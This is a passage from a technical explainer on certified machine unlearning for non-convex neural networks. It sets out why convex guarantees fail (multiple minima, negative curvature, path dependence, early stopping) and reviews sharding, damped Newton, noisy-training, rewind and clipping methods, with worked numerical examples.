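If each run instead draws its starting weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, about 51% of runs on the full data end on the right, compared with 49% of retraining runs. The local method stays on the right in 51% of cases, which is close enough to retraining for the choice of valley to satisfy a certificate with ε = 0.04 and δ = 0. The landscape is the same for random and fixed starts. Separate minima do the most harm when the forget set is large enough to create or destroy a valley, or when runs share a fixed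 start, as in fine-tuning a pretrained network.

Real networks have many minima, some of which differ only in the order of their neurons. In *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, Cheng and Amiri (2026) examined straight lines between the weights of different networks and concluded that most approximate unlearning methods produce models that work differently internally from retrained ones. They also found that ending in the right basin, a region without high loss between its points, is not enough, because models in the same basin can differ substantially on measures of privacy.

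### Zero and negative curvature

In a model with many weights, a Newton step divides the slope by the curvature separately along each eigenvector of the Hessian. The curvature along an eigenvector is its eigenvalue. In a strongly convex loss, all the eigenvalues are positive and none is close to zero. The table shows the step for a slope of 0.01 when an eigenvalue is negative or close to zero, and how the step changes with damping, which adds a constant to every eigenvalue.

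| Eigenvalue | Newton step | Step with damping of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.001 | −0.0006 |
| 1 | −0.01 | −0.0014 |
| 0.001 | −10 | −0.0017 |
| 0 | undefined | −0.0017 |
| −5 | +0.002 (uphill) | −0.01 |

If the Hessian has an eigenvalue of zero, the Newton step is undefined, and an eigenvalue near zero makes the step very large. A negative eigenvalue reverses the step's direction. If training on the double valley stops at w = 0.2, on the side of the hill, the retain-set slope is −0.668, so the minimum at 0.987 is downhill to the right. But the curvature there is −3.52, so the Newton step goes left to 0.01, near the top of the hill. A Newton step always goes to the point where the quadratic approximation is flat, and because the approximation at 0.2 curves downward, that point is a maximum.

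*Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) reports that the smallest Hessian eigenvalue of a ResNet, a common type of convolutional network, was about −5. The penalty on the network's weights was of the order of 0.0001, far too weak to make the curvature positive in every direction. Damping would have to exceed 5 to do that. As the last column of the table shows, damping of 6 shortens the step in the direction with an eigenvalue of 1 to a seventh of its proper length.

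Bae and colleagues explain that the damped step minimises the approximate retain-set loss plus a penalty on distance from the old weights. It therefore approximates warm-start retraining that stays near the old weights, whereas unlearning has to match retraining from scratch.

Another common repair replaces the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which keeps the curvature from the loss function and drops the curvature from the network itself. Bae and colleagues note that the matrix's eigenvalues are never negative if the loss is convex in the network's outputs. In the double valley, the Gauss–Newton curvature is 8w², or 0.32 at w = 0.2. The step now points downhill but overshoots to about 2.3, well past the minimum, so this matrix usually needs damping too.

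Schioppa and colleagues propose changing the weights only along directions with substantial curvature and holding them fixed along the rest, which makes the calculation stable. In the two-weight example, though, the flat direction is the difference between w₁ and w₂. That difference contains the information about the deleted point, so holding it fixed preserves the information.

Penalties on the weights do not remove every flat direction in a transformer. Its self-attention layers compute how much each position in a text draws on every other position by multiplying two sets of numbers, called queries and keys. In the standard design, rotating the query and key weights together changes neither these products nor the total size of the weights. The loss and a squared penalty both stay the same, so the Hessian at a minimum still has eigenvalues of zero.

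### Training paths that separate

Suppose two training runs use the same loss and the same order of data but have slightly different weights. In a direction with curvature h, a gradient step multiplies the distance between them by 1 − ηh, where η is the step size. If the curvature is at least μ everywhere and the steps are small enough, this factor is at most 1 − ημ. With ημ = 0.01, a thousand steps multiply the distance by at most 0.99 to the power 1,000, or about 0.00004. Where the curvature is −μ, the factor is 1.01, and a thousand steps multiply the distance by about 21,000.

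Deleting a point also changes the steps. Suppose its absence shifts each step by k, always in the same direction. After a thousand steps, the two runs are about 100 times k apart in the strongly convex case, because the effects of earlier shifts fade. They are 1,000 times k apart if the curvature is zero, and about two million times k apart if it is negative throughout.

*Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) builds certificates for contractive training, in which runs move closer together, and names non-linear training dynamics as the main obstacle to extending them to deep networks. Certificates for non-convex losses have to allow for the distance between runs growing. The noise in *Rewind-to-Delete* (Mu and Klabjan, 2024) contains the factor 1 + ηL raised to the number of unlearning steps, where η is the learning rate and L limits how quickly the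 gradient can change.

#### Unrolling the training run

If the end of training depends on the path, a developer could try to trace a point's effect through every step. Thudi, Deza and colleagues (2021), in *Unrolling SGD*, worked out what this would involve. Let g₁ and g₂ be the slopes at the starting weights w₀ for the first and second batches of data, and let H₂ be the Hessian for the second batch. After two steps of stochastic gradient descent, the weights are approximately

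w₂ ≈ w₀ − η(g₁ + g₂) + η²·H₂g₁

The last term appears because the first step changes the point where the second gradient is computed. Over a longer run, the expansion is a sum of gradients at w₀, which does not depend on the order of the data, plus a sum of Hessian terms, each of which depends on the terms for earlier steps.

The first part is easy to undo by adding the deleted point's slope back, once for each time the point appeared. Thudi and colleagues call this single gradient unlearning. An example with one weight shows what it misses. Point A has input 1 and target 1, point B has input 3 and target 6, the loss is half the squared error, and training takes one step on each with η = 0.1 from w = 0. Deleting B gives:

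| Order of training | Trained weight | After adding back B's slope | Retrained on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 1.81 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| B, then A | 1.72 | −0.08 | 0.10 |

The errors, 0.09 and 0.18, are the same size as the order-dependent terms, but they can become much larger. If fifty steps on A follow the step on B, they shrink B's effect on the weight from 1.8 to 0.009, but the method still subtracts 1.8. Convexity removes the need to trace the path, because a long enough run ends at the same minimum whatever happened on the way. It does not make the path easier to trace, since these errors occur even though the loss is strongly convex.

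With one example per batch, removing the order-dependent terms would take about as much computation as retraining; with b examples per batch, it would take about 1/b as much. Even if the calculation keeps only the terms in η², a point that appears once in t steps affects t − 1 of them. Some contain the point's Hessian multiplied by an earlier gradient, and the others contain its gradient multiplied by a later Hessian. Each term takes at least as much computation as a gradient.

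Thudi and colleagues therefore leave these terms in place and estimate their size, which they call the unlearning error:

e = η² · ‖wₜ − w₀‖ · σ · (t − 1)/2

Here σ is the largest absolute curvature at each training step, averaged over all steps. The estimate grows with the number of steps, the distance the weights have moved and the curvature. It is zero for a single step or a loss with no curvature, where the order-free sum is exact.

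To test the estimate, they removed one batch from a training run, repeated the run without it from the same starting weights, and measured the distance between the unlearned and retrained weights. For a ResNet on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation between the estimate and the true distance was 0.93 when they varied the length of a run from random weights, and 0.97 when the run started from a network already trained for 80 epochs (passes through the data). The estimate and the distance both rise with the number of steps, which accounts for part of the correlation. The test also covers only a single missing batch in otherwise identical runs, so it does not show how far the unlearned weights are from those produced by retraining with a new seed.

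Based on the formula, Thudi and colleagues trained models so that their weights would move less, by adding a penalty on the spread of the model's outputs. For DistilBERT, a small language model that they fine-tuned to classify film reviews, the distance from the retrained weights fell from 4.35 to 0.57 while accuracy stayed at about 92%. But for the ResNet, cutting the estimated error by a quarter lowered accuracy from 77% to 73%, and a penalty strong enough to cut the error by nine tenths lowered accuracy to 35%.

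#### A nearby minimum that retraining may miss

Schioppa and colleagues distinguish the conditions required for influence functions from those required for unlearning. Their first theorem extends the argument behind influence functions to non-convex losses. If the Hessian is invertible at a stationary point, where the slope of the loss is zero, a small change in the weight of a training point moves the stationary point smoothly to a nearby position. If the original stationary point was a strict local minimum, the new one is also a local minimum as long as the change is small enough.

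In the double valley, the influence function describes the move from 1.012 to 0.987, but it works only over a limited range. If the linear term in the loss is a·w, the deletion above changes a from −0.1 to 0.1. The right valley disappears when a reaches about 1.54, where its curvature drops to zero. Deleting a forget set that pushed a to 1.6 would therefore leave no minimum on the right for the influence function to approximate. Gradient descent would then move into the only remaining valley and reach the same minimum as retraining.

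The theorem does not guarantee that retraining from scratch will reach the nearby stationary point. Schioppa and colleagues consider this a more serious problem than the lack of convexity, so they also studied the training path. Their second theorem expresses a training point's effect on the final weights as the sum of its direct effects at each step plus a sum of Hessian terms, which carry earlier effects forward. A third theorem bounds the distance between the original run and one with a changed loss, and this bound grows exponentially with the sum of the step sizes.

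This limit alone does not prove that runs separate, because it would be the same for a strongly convex loss with the same maximum curvature, where the distance stays small. The evidence for separation comes from their experiments on a ResNet and on BERT, a transformer for language tasks. They took a partly trained network, gave 16 training points extra weight and continued training with the same batches in the same order. The distance from the unchanged run grew exponentially, quickly at first and then more slowly. In the slower phase, the fitted rates were between 30 and 130 per unit of summed step size. At a step size of 0.00001, every thousand steps therefore multiplied the distance by between 1.3 and 3.7.

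Predictions from influence functions deteriorated accordingly. Schioppa and colleagues reduced the weight of single training points and compared the predicted changes in test loss with the actual ones. For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps but soon fell to around zero. For the ResNet, it started lower and also declined. They conclude that influence functions can predict the effect of a short period of further training but not of retraining.

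#### When small changes matter

Changing a network's weights affects the outcome much more at the start of training than later. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of identical ResNets on the same batches and altered the weights of one copy once. They then measured the barrier between the two final networks, which is the rise in loss along the straight line from one set of weights to the other. Changing a single weight at the start of training produced a barrier, so the copies had ended in different basins. The same changes had much less effect when made only 0.5% of the way through training. After the halfway point, only very large changes, about a tenth of the scale of the initial weights, still produced a barrier. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) likewise found a chaotic early phase followed by a stable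 one.

The distance between the copies did not grow exponentially in Kwok and colleagues' experiments, unlike in the earlier BERT and ResNet runs of Schioppa and colleagues. Kwok and colleagues changed the weights once, whereas Schioppa and colleagues changed the loss at every step, so the growth rate may depend on the kind of disturbance. Pretraining usually made networks far more stable, though for some language tasks longer pretraining made fine-tuning less stable.

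For unlearning, the early phase matters most, because retraining from scratch omits the forget set from the first step. This sensitivity rules out calculating where one particular run would have ended, but not necessarily certified unlearning, which compares distributions. If changing one weight can send a run to another basin, changing the seed can too, and the share of runs that end in each basin, over many seeds, may hardly depend on the deleted point. In the double valley with random starting weights, individual runs near the top of the hill switch sides, but the share in one valley changes only from 51% to 49%.

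### Training that stops early

Developers often stop training a network before the loss reaches a minimum, to save computation or avoid overfitting. Stopping early makes the formulas inaccurate even for the simplest convex model. In the earlier example with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, nine gradient steps from 0 with η = 0.1 bring the weight to 3.46, short of the minimum at 4. Retraining for nine steps without the 10 gives 1.73.

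A Newton step computed from the slope on the retain set goes to 2, the minimum that neither run reached before stopping. The shortcut that uses only the deleted point's slope does worse, giving 1.28, because it treats the unfinished part of training as an effect of the deleted point.

Bae and colleagues measured this effect in real models by comparing influence estimates with retraining. It was negligible for logistic regression trained to convergence, but it was the largest source of disagreement for a two-layer transformer trained for ten epochs.

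### Kinks and unbounded slopes

Smoothness can fail as well. Many convolutional networks use the ReLU function, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Suppose a model outputs max(0, w), the target is 1, and the loss is half the squared error. The slope of the loss is −1 just to the right of w = 0 and zero everywhere to the left. At w = −0.2, both the slope and the curvature are therefore zero, and a method that starts there does not move, although the minimum is at w = 1.

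Replacing ReLU with a smooth function removes the kinks, but stacking layers can still make the curvature of the loss unbounded. For example, a network that multiplies two weights and has the target 1 has the loss (w₁w₂ − 1)². Its curvature in the direction of w₁ is 2w₂², which has no upper limit. Proofs for deep networks can handle this by restricting the weights to a bounded region, as Schioppa and colleagues do in their third theorem.

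A related property is being Lipschitz in the input, which means that a function's output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. In *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) point out that convolutional networks with ReLU have this property because each layer does, and prove that standard self-attention does not. Their proof uses a position whose input is zero, which draws equally on every position in the sequence. The rate at which its output responds to its own input grows with the variance of the inputs. For the one-dimensional sequence 0, s, −s, with the learned weights set to 1, this rate is (2s² + 1)/3, which equals 1 for s = 1 and 6,667 for s = 100.

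*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) describes self-attention as locally but not globally Lipschitz, with a bound that grows with sequence length and input size. A global bound fails only if inputs can be arbitrarily large, and *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that this is not a significant limitation in practice, because a transformer has a finite set of possible inputs. Unlearning proofs also need limits on how the loss changes with the weights, and limiting the inputs does not provide them. Still, smoothness is a less fundamental obstacle for transformers than flat directions or the path of training, though the constants may be too large for a useful guarantee.

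The table shows how four assumptions of the convex proofs apply to three types of model. The entries for logistic regression are for models with a squared penalty, bounded inputs and far fewer weights than data points.

| Assumption | Logistic regression | Convolutional networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique minimum | Holds | Fails: many minima, and small early changes can lead to different basins (Kwok and colleagues) | Fails: many minima, including rotated copies of the query and key weights |
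| Invertible Hessian | Holds: the penalty sets a minimum curvature | Not guaranteed: a ResNet had an eigenvalue of about −5 (Schioppa and colleagues) | Fails at a minimum in the standard design: rotations leave eigenvalues of zero |
| Smoothness | Holds | Fails at ReLU kinks, although outputs are Lipschitz in the inputs (Kim and colleagues) | Can hold in a bounded region with smooth activations; self-attention is not Lipschitz for unbounded inputs (Kim and colleagues) |
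| Exact convergence | Achievable to high precision | Rare, because developers often stop early | Rare; the largest source of error in a small language model (Bae and colleagues) |

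## Guarantees that do not need convexity, and their price

A certificate does not require convexity. In an extreme example from Mu and Klabjan, a procedure that ignores the data and draws every weight from a fixed Gaussian distribution satisfies the definition perfectly, but the resulting model is useless. A method's usefulness depends on how much accuracy it loses and how much computation it needs for a given ε.

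Differential privacy is a more practical example. It works for any shape of loss, and a developer who trains this way doesn't have to do anything when a deletion request arrives. But the protection weakens as requests accumulate, because training that guarantees ε for one point guarantees only kε for k points, and δ grows too. In *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025) trained the last layers of an image classifier with differential privacy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes. They allowed ε = 50 for a forget set of 0.5% of the images, or 0.2 per image. Accuracy never passed 20%, while ordinary retraining reached 60%.

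### Sharded training

Bourtoule and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed a method that is exact for any model. They called it SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated:

1. Split the training data at random into S parts, called shards.
2. Train a separate network on each shard, sharing nothing between them.
3. To classify an input, run all S networks and take a majority vote.
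4. To delete a point, retrain only the network whose shard contained it.

The other networks never saw the deleted point, so they need no correction. The new network has the same distribution as one trained on the reduced shard. This argument holds for any loss. However, the comparison is with retraining with the same shards, not with retraining one network on all the retained data.

With 20 shards, one deletion takes about a twentieth of the compute of a full retraining. The saving disappears quickly when requests arrive in batches. Twenty randomly chosen points fall into about 13 different shards, and 100 points affect nearly all of the shards. *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) lists large models and batches of deletions as the main weaknesses of exact methods.

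Slicing shortens retraining a little. Each network receives its shard in slices, and the developer saves a checkpoint before adding each slice. Retraining can then restart from the last checkpoint saved before the deleted point was added. If every stage makes the same number of passes over the slices received so far, this saves at most a third of the work on average, however many slices there are.

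Accuracy can drop too, because each of the 20 networks learns from only 5% of the data. Voting recovers some of the loss, but results will still be less accurate on tasks that need many examples of rare cases. The developer must also choose this design before the first training run, and then store and run 20 networks instead of one.

### A damped Newton step inside a ball

Zhang and colleagues keep the Newton step from the convex proofs, but they damp the Hessian and set a limit B on the length of the weight vector, which confines all the weights to a ball. Training enforces the limit by moving the weights back to the surface of the ball whenever a step takes them outside. After a deletion, the method works as follows:

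1. Compute the slope g and the Hessian H of the retain-set loss at the trained weights w*.
2. Move to w* − (H + λI)⁻¹g, where the damping λ exceeds the size of every eigenvalue of H.
3. Add Gaussian noise to every weight, with standard deviation σ = Δ·√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε, where Δ is an upper bound on the distance from the retrained weights.

The proof assumes that the Hessian changes by at most γ per unit of distance. Let r be the distance between the trained and the retrained weights. Changes in curvature along the way contribute at most ½γr² to the error of the step, and damping contributes λr. Dividing by the smallest curvature after damping, λ + h, where h is the smallest eigenvalue of H, turns these into a distance. Both sets of weights lie in the ball, so r is at most 2B, which gives

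Δ = 2B(γB + λ)/(λ + h)

For a loss with curvature of at least μ everywhere, no damping is necessary and the bound becomes Δ = 2γB²/μ.

For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues list B = 20, γ = 1, λ = 200 and h = 0. These values give Δ = 44, compared with 4 for a strongly convex loss with μ = 200. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the noise on each weight would need a standard deviation of 213, although the whole weight vector has a norm of at most 20.

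More damping cannot solve this problem. As λ grows, Δ approaches 2B, which is 40 here. Any two points in the ball are at most 2B apart, so a developer who skipped the Newton step and returned the trained weights would have the same bound. The formula gives a bound below 2B only if h exceeds γB, which requires the loss to curve steeply upward in every direction.

The bound covers every minimum in the ball, so it holds whichever one retraining finds. For the same reason, it is as large for one deletion as for ten thousand, and it does not shrink as the dataset grows, unlike the earlier bounds for convex models.

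Zhang and colleagues also measured the distance from the retrained weights on CIFAR-10:

| Damping λ | Bound on the distance | Measured distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35,078 | 26.51 |
| 10 | 390 | 26.18 |
| 100 | 78 | 26.17 |
| 10,000 | 44 | 26.17 |

Damping of 10,000 makes the Newton step so short that the weights hardly move, so 26.17 must be close to the original distance between the trained and retrained networks. The undamped step left the weights slightly further than that from the retrained ones. In this test, damping improved the bound by a factor of 800, but no version of the step brought the weights noticeably closer to the retrained ones.

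The bounds in the table are also too low. Inverting the Hessian of a large network is impractical, so the method estimates the step from a sample of Hessians, which adds a second error term. Zhang and colleagues later corrected this term by multiplying it by λ + L, where L is an upper limit on the curvature, but the published figures match the uncorrected formula. With a million weights, L = 1 and a 10% chance of failure, the corrected term alone exceeds 2,500 at any level of damping.

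In their main experiments, they chose the noise first, with a standard deviation of 0.001 for the CIFAR-10 network, and then calculated the certificate. They report ε between 100 and 5,000, with δ between 0.1 and 1. At ε = 100, the definition allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about 10⁴³, and δ = 1 allows any difference. Their listed settings for the CIFAR-10 network imply an even weaker certificate, with ε of at least 99,000 at δ = 0.1. They also set γ and L to 1 and h to 0 instead of measuring them, although h can be negative in a real network.

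With so little noise, accuracy on new data stayed at 83%, and unlearning was more than ten times faster than retraining. But the network still classified 87.8% of the forget set correctly, compared with 88.0% before unlearning and 82.7% after retraining. On the other two datasets, the scores on the forget set moved more than halfway towards those of the retrained networks.

Guo and Cao (2026), in *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift*, found that the single-step method loses more accuracy when the forget set differs from the rest of the data. This is common in real requests, which may come mainly from one country or concern one sensitive topic. Guo and Cao replace the single step with several shorter ones, each confined to a region where the quadratic approximation is reliable, so they can use the curvature near the path instead of a worst case over all weights.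 Their bound is on the slope that remains after the last step, but in a non-convex loss even a slope of zero would not show that retraining ends at the same weights.

### Noise at every training step

Adding random noise to training can give even a non-convex loss a single target, a probability distribution over the weights. In noisy gradient descent, each step goes downhill and then adds Gaussian noise to the weights. The weights keep moving, but after enough steps their distribution stops changing. *Certified Machine Unlearning via Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Chien, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proves that this limiting distribution is unique, even without convexity, if the weights stay in a bounded region and the gradient of the loss is continuous.

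A developer who trains in this way can unlearn by continuing the noisy steps on the retain set. The distribution then moves from the limit for the full data to the limit for the retain set. The difficulty is the time this takes, as the double valley from the previous section shows. Suppose that each step is

new w = w − η · slope + √(2ηv) · z

where z is a random number from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, η = 0.01 and v = 0.1. In the long run, a model trained on the full data spends just under 90% of its time in the right valley. After the deletion, it should spend just under 90% of its time in the left one. To get there, the weight has to cross the hill, which takes about a million steps on average. If the developer halves v to make the final model more accurate, the average rises to about eight billion steps.

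When the loss is strongly convex, there is no barrier for a run to cross. Each step multiplies the distance between two runs by 1 − ημ, and multiplies the proof's measure of how distinguishable they are by the square of that factor. With ημ = 0.01, five hundred steps reduce the measure about 23,000-fold. If the loss is convex but not strongly convex, the measure falls only in proportion to the number of steps. Where the loss curves downward, this argument gives no reduction.

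Chien and colleagues therefore assume convexity for the certificate. They also need numerical limits on the slope and the curvature, because the step size must not exceed 1/L. Under these conditions, their method matched the accuracy of earlier gradient-based methods with 2% of the gradient computations when it used small batches and 10% when it used the full data.

Two other certificates cover some non-convex losses. *Forget Unlearning* (Chourasia and Shah, 2023) assumes a smooth, bounded loss. *Langevin Unlearning* (2024), another paper by Chien and colleagues, assumes smoothness and an isoperimetric inequality, a condition on how well connected the limiting distribution is. When the loss has two valleys separated by a high hill, such an inequality holds only with a very poor constant, which reflects how long noisy training takes to cross from one valley to the other.

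Koloskova and colleagues point out that both methods need the actual value of the smoothness constant to set the noise. This value is hard to compute for a modern network. Mu and Klabjan left *Langevin Unlearning* out of their experiments, citing its own statement that the non-convex bound "is not tight enough to be applied in practice" because it depends exponentially on several settings.

### Rewinding to a checkpoint

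*Rewind-to-Delete*, Mu and Klabjan's method, leaves training almost unchanged. The developer runs T steps of ordinary gradient descent, saves a checkpoint r steps before the end, and adds noise to the final weights before using the model. After a deletion, the developer returns to the checkpoint, takes r steps on the retain set, and adds noise again.

The certificate compares the result with retraining from the same initial weights. The proof follows the gap between the two runs:

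1. Up to the checkpoint, the runs use slightly different losses. If k of the n points are in the forget set and no point's loss has a slope above C, each step adds at most 2ηCk/n to the gap.
2. Each step can also stretch the existing gap, by a factor of at most 1 + ηL·n/(n − k).
3. After the checkpoint, both runs use the same loss, so each step only stretches the gap, by a factor of at most 1 + ηL.
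4. Gaussian noise proportional to the final gap hides the difference.

The required standard deviation is

σ = 2(k/n)·(C/L)·h·√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε

where

h = ((1 + ηL·n/(n − k))^(T − r) − 1)·(1 + ηL)^r

Like the convex bounds, this one depends on the share of the data that the developer deletes, but h grows exponentially with the number of training steps. The table gives σ for a forget set of 1% of the data, with ε = 1, δ = 0.00001, ηL = 0.01 and C/L = 1.

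| Share of training repeated | σ for 100 steps | σ for 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17 | 2,244 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 2,121 |
| 90% | 0.025 | 1,300 |
| 99% | 0.003 | 194 |
| All | 0 | 0 |

Repeating half of the training removes over a third of the noise for the short run but about 5% for the long run, where even repeating 90% leaves more than half. The formula assumes that every step stretches the gap as much as the curvature limit allows. Kwok and colleagues found that small disturbances had little effect late in training, so real networks probably do much better than this in that phase, but a certificate would require a proof.

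Developers can use the method even if they did not save a checkpoint. A gradient step calculates new weights from the old weights and the slope there, so undoing it means solving for the old weights. If the step size is below 1/L, developers can do this by minimising a convex function, even though the training loss is not convex. Repeating this r times reconstructs the checkpoint.

Mu and Klabjan tested the method on a ResNet that labels photographs of 100 celebrities as male or female, and deleted all the photographs of a few celebrities. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other. With noise of σ = 0.01 and 74% of the training repeated, AUC on test photographs was 0.953, compared with 0.984 for retraining without noise. The same noise had almost no effect on a smaller network that predicts the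 length of hospital stays.

These experiments do not fully meet the theorem's conditions, which are that every step uses all the training data and that the limits on slope and curvature are valid. Mu and Klabjan used large batches and estimated the limits by sampling, so their values of ε are also estimates. The theorem for general non-convex losses guarantees only that the average squared slope along the path becomes small, so the model may end near any stationary point, including one with poor accuracy.

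### Clipping and noisy fine-tuning

Koloskova and colleagues need neither smoothness nor a particular kind of original training. Their main method enforces the limits that the proof requires by clipping, which means shortening a vector to a maximum length if it is longer:

1. Clip the trained weights to length B.
2. Compute the gradient on a batch of retained data and clip it to length c.
3. Take a step of size η along the clipped gradient, optionally with a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero, and add Gaussian noise to every weight.
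4. Repeat the second and third steps until there have been T noisy steps, then train normally on the retain set.

The final stage cannot weaken the certificate, because two distributions of weights that are hard to tell apart remain so after any further training that does not use the forget set.

For the noisy steps, the proof compares this run with one that applies the same procedure to a model trained only on the retain set. The two clipped models are at most 2B apart. Without the penalty, each step increases the gap by at most 2ηc, because neither clipped gradient is longer than c. The noise therefore has to hide a total of 2B + 2ηcT, but it can hide a part of this at each step. The required standard deviation per step is

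σ = (3/ε)·√(ln(1/δ)/T)·(B + ηcT)

With B = c = 1, η = 0.001, T = 1,000, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, σ is about 0.64. Output perturbation, which clips the weights and adds all the noise at once, would need 9.7. The thousand independent additions of noise sum to a standard deviation of about 20, which is more than output perturbation adds, but the training steps between them can repair some of the damage the noise does.

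The optional penalty shrinks the gap at every step, but it also shrinks the original model's contribution. One listed setting halves the weights at each of eleven steps, which reduces that contribution about 2,000-fold.

A second version clips the weights after each step instead of clipping the gradient. Each addition of noise then multiplies δ by a constant factor. If the noise has a standard deviation equal to the clipping length and ε = 1, this factor is about 0.51, so 18 steps reduce δ from 1 to below 0.00001.

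Koloskova and colleagues tested both versions on a CIFAR-10 network with 20,000 weights, after choosing a random 10% of the images as the forget set. They counted the epochs that each method needed to reach a given accuracy:

| Accuracy | Retraining | Output perturbation | Clipped gradients | Clipped weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 40% | 18 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 30 | 25 | 23 | 24 |

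The saving fell from as much as half at 30% accuracy to about a fifth at 50%. It was smaller still for three new layers trained on top of a frozen ResNet that had been pretrained on public images. Reaching 60% accuracy on CIFAR-100 then took 32 epochs, compared with 34 for retraining.

Koloskova and colleagues plot one run in which the noisy steps reduced accuracy almost to zero, but normal training overtook retraining from scratch after about one epoch. They conclude that the damaged network still contained useful information from the original training.

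Their proof limits how much information that can be. It requires only that the second starting point lie inside the ball, so that point could be an untrained network. Suppose the whole procedure reaches a certain accuracy in 5% of runs that start from untrained weights. With ε = 1, it can then reach that accuracy in at most about 14% of runs that start from the trained model. A certificate this strong hides the original training on the retain set as well as on the forget set. If the method still has a large advantage over retraining, most of that advantage must come from something else, such as a better scale for the starting weights.

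The actual noise was weaker than this. For clipped gradients, the listed settings and the detailed version of the theorem give ε of about 6.6 at δ = 0.00001, not the stated 1. The weaker noise could leave more of what the original model learned in place. It also makes the comparison with output perturbation uneven, because the noise listed for output perturbation does match ε = 1.

The noise also grows with the number of weights. At the same σ, the noise vector added to a network with a billion weights would be about 220 times as long as the one added to the 20,000-weight network. Koloskova and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method.

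### Locating the retrained weights or hiding the difference

The convex methods calculate where retraining would end and add only enough noise to hide a small error in that calculation. The methods for non-convex losses mostly do without this calculation. Sharding confines each point's influence to one network. *Rewind-to-Delete* limits how far two training runs can move apart, and needs enough noise or repeated training to cover the worst case. The bounds of Zhang and colleagues and of Koloskova and colleagues start from the width of a ball, so they would hold even if the developer deleted most of the dataset.

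A better method would take advantage of deletions that change little. Doikov and Koloskova (2026), in *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning*, show how to do this for convex losses. With a squared penalty that gives a curvature of at least μ, the distance between the trained and retrained weights is at most

(k/n)·p/μ

where p is the length of the gradient of the deleted points' average loss, including the penalty, at the retrained weights. If the retrained model predicts the deleted data well, p is usually small and the two minima are close together.

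The four-number example behaves the same way, although its curvature comes from the loss rather than a penalty. Deleting the 10, which the retrained model predicts badly, moved the best weight by 2, but deleting the 3 would move it by only 0.33.

For logistic regression and similar linear models, Doikov and Koloskova turn this bound into an algorithm that takes several damped Newton steps and then adds noise. Damping shortens the steps, but it is proportional to the remaining slope, so it fades as the weights approach the new minimum. The algorithm adds less noise in directions where the retained data determine the weights more precisely. The number of steps depends mainly on how much data the developer removes and how badly the original model predicts it. A stricter certificate or a more accurate result adds only a logarithmic number of steps.

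The distance bound does not carry over to non-convex losses. In the W-shaped landscape, the weights 1.41 and −1.41 give identical predictions but are 2.8 apart. Good predictions on the forget set therefore show that the retrained model behaves like the original there, but its weights may still be far away. A certificate for the weights has to cover that distance even when it affects no predictions.

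None of the experiments above achieves both a proved ε near 1 and accuracy close to that of full retraining for ordinary training of a network as large as a ResNet. It is unknown whether a better method could. Regehr and colleagues name extending their accuracy limits to non-convex losses as a goal for future work.

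## Comparisons of separately trained networks: many weights, similar behaviour

In the W-shaped landscape, w and −w give the same predictions. In a deep network, far more sets of weights can compute the same function, so an unlearning method needs a target other than one particular set of weights.

### Reordering and rescaling

A small network with one input x and two hidden ReLU units computes

f(x) = a₁ · max(0, u₁x) + a₂ · max(0, u₂x)

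With incoming weights u = (1, −1) and outgoing weights a = (1, 1), one unit responds to positive inputs and the other to negative ones, so the output is the absolute value of x. Suppose this is the retrained model. The table compares it with four other networks.

| Network | u | a | Distance from the retrained model | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units swapped | (−1, 1) | (1, 1) | 2.83 | Correct |
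| One unit rescaled | (10, −1) | (0.1, 1) | 9.04 | Correct |
| Average of the retrained and swapped networks | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 1.41 | Zero for every input |
| One outgoing weight changed | (1, −1) | (1, 1.5) | 0.50 | 50% too large for negative inputs |

The average of two correct solutions is useless here. Both wrong networks are closer to the retrained model than either correct network is, so distance in weight space would rank these networks in the wrong order.

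Swapping units in any hidden layer leaves the network's output unchanged if the next layer's weights are reordered to match. A layer of 512 units has 512! orderings, a number with 1,167 digits. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) gives a figure of about 10³⁴⁹⁸ equivalent orderings for a network with three layers of this width.

Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 does not change the network's function, because ReLU passes positive factors through unchanged. A squared penalty determines the scale, since it is smallest when the unit's incoming and outgoing weights have equal sums of squares. It does not determine the order of the units, because swapping two of them leaves the penalty the same. The penalty that gives logistic regression a unique minimum therefore does not guarantee one for a network with hidden units.

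The many possible orderings of a layer's units cause difficulty for methods and tests that compare only two sets of weights. They do not by themselves rule out certified unlearning, because developers usually draw the starting weights of all units in a layer from the same distribution, which makes every ordering equally likely in both the original and the retrained model.

Models with similar weights can also behave differently. In *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) give the example of a model that outputs a·b·x. If a is 1,000 and b is 0.001, the output is x, and adding 0.001 to b doubles it. They conclude that closeness in weights is neither necessary nor sufficient for similar behaviour.

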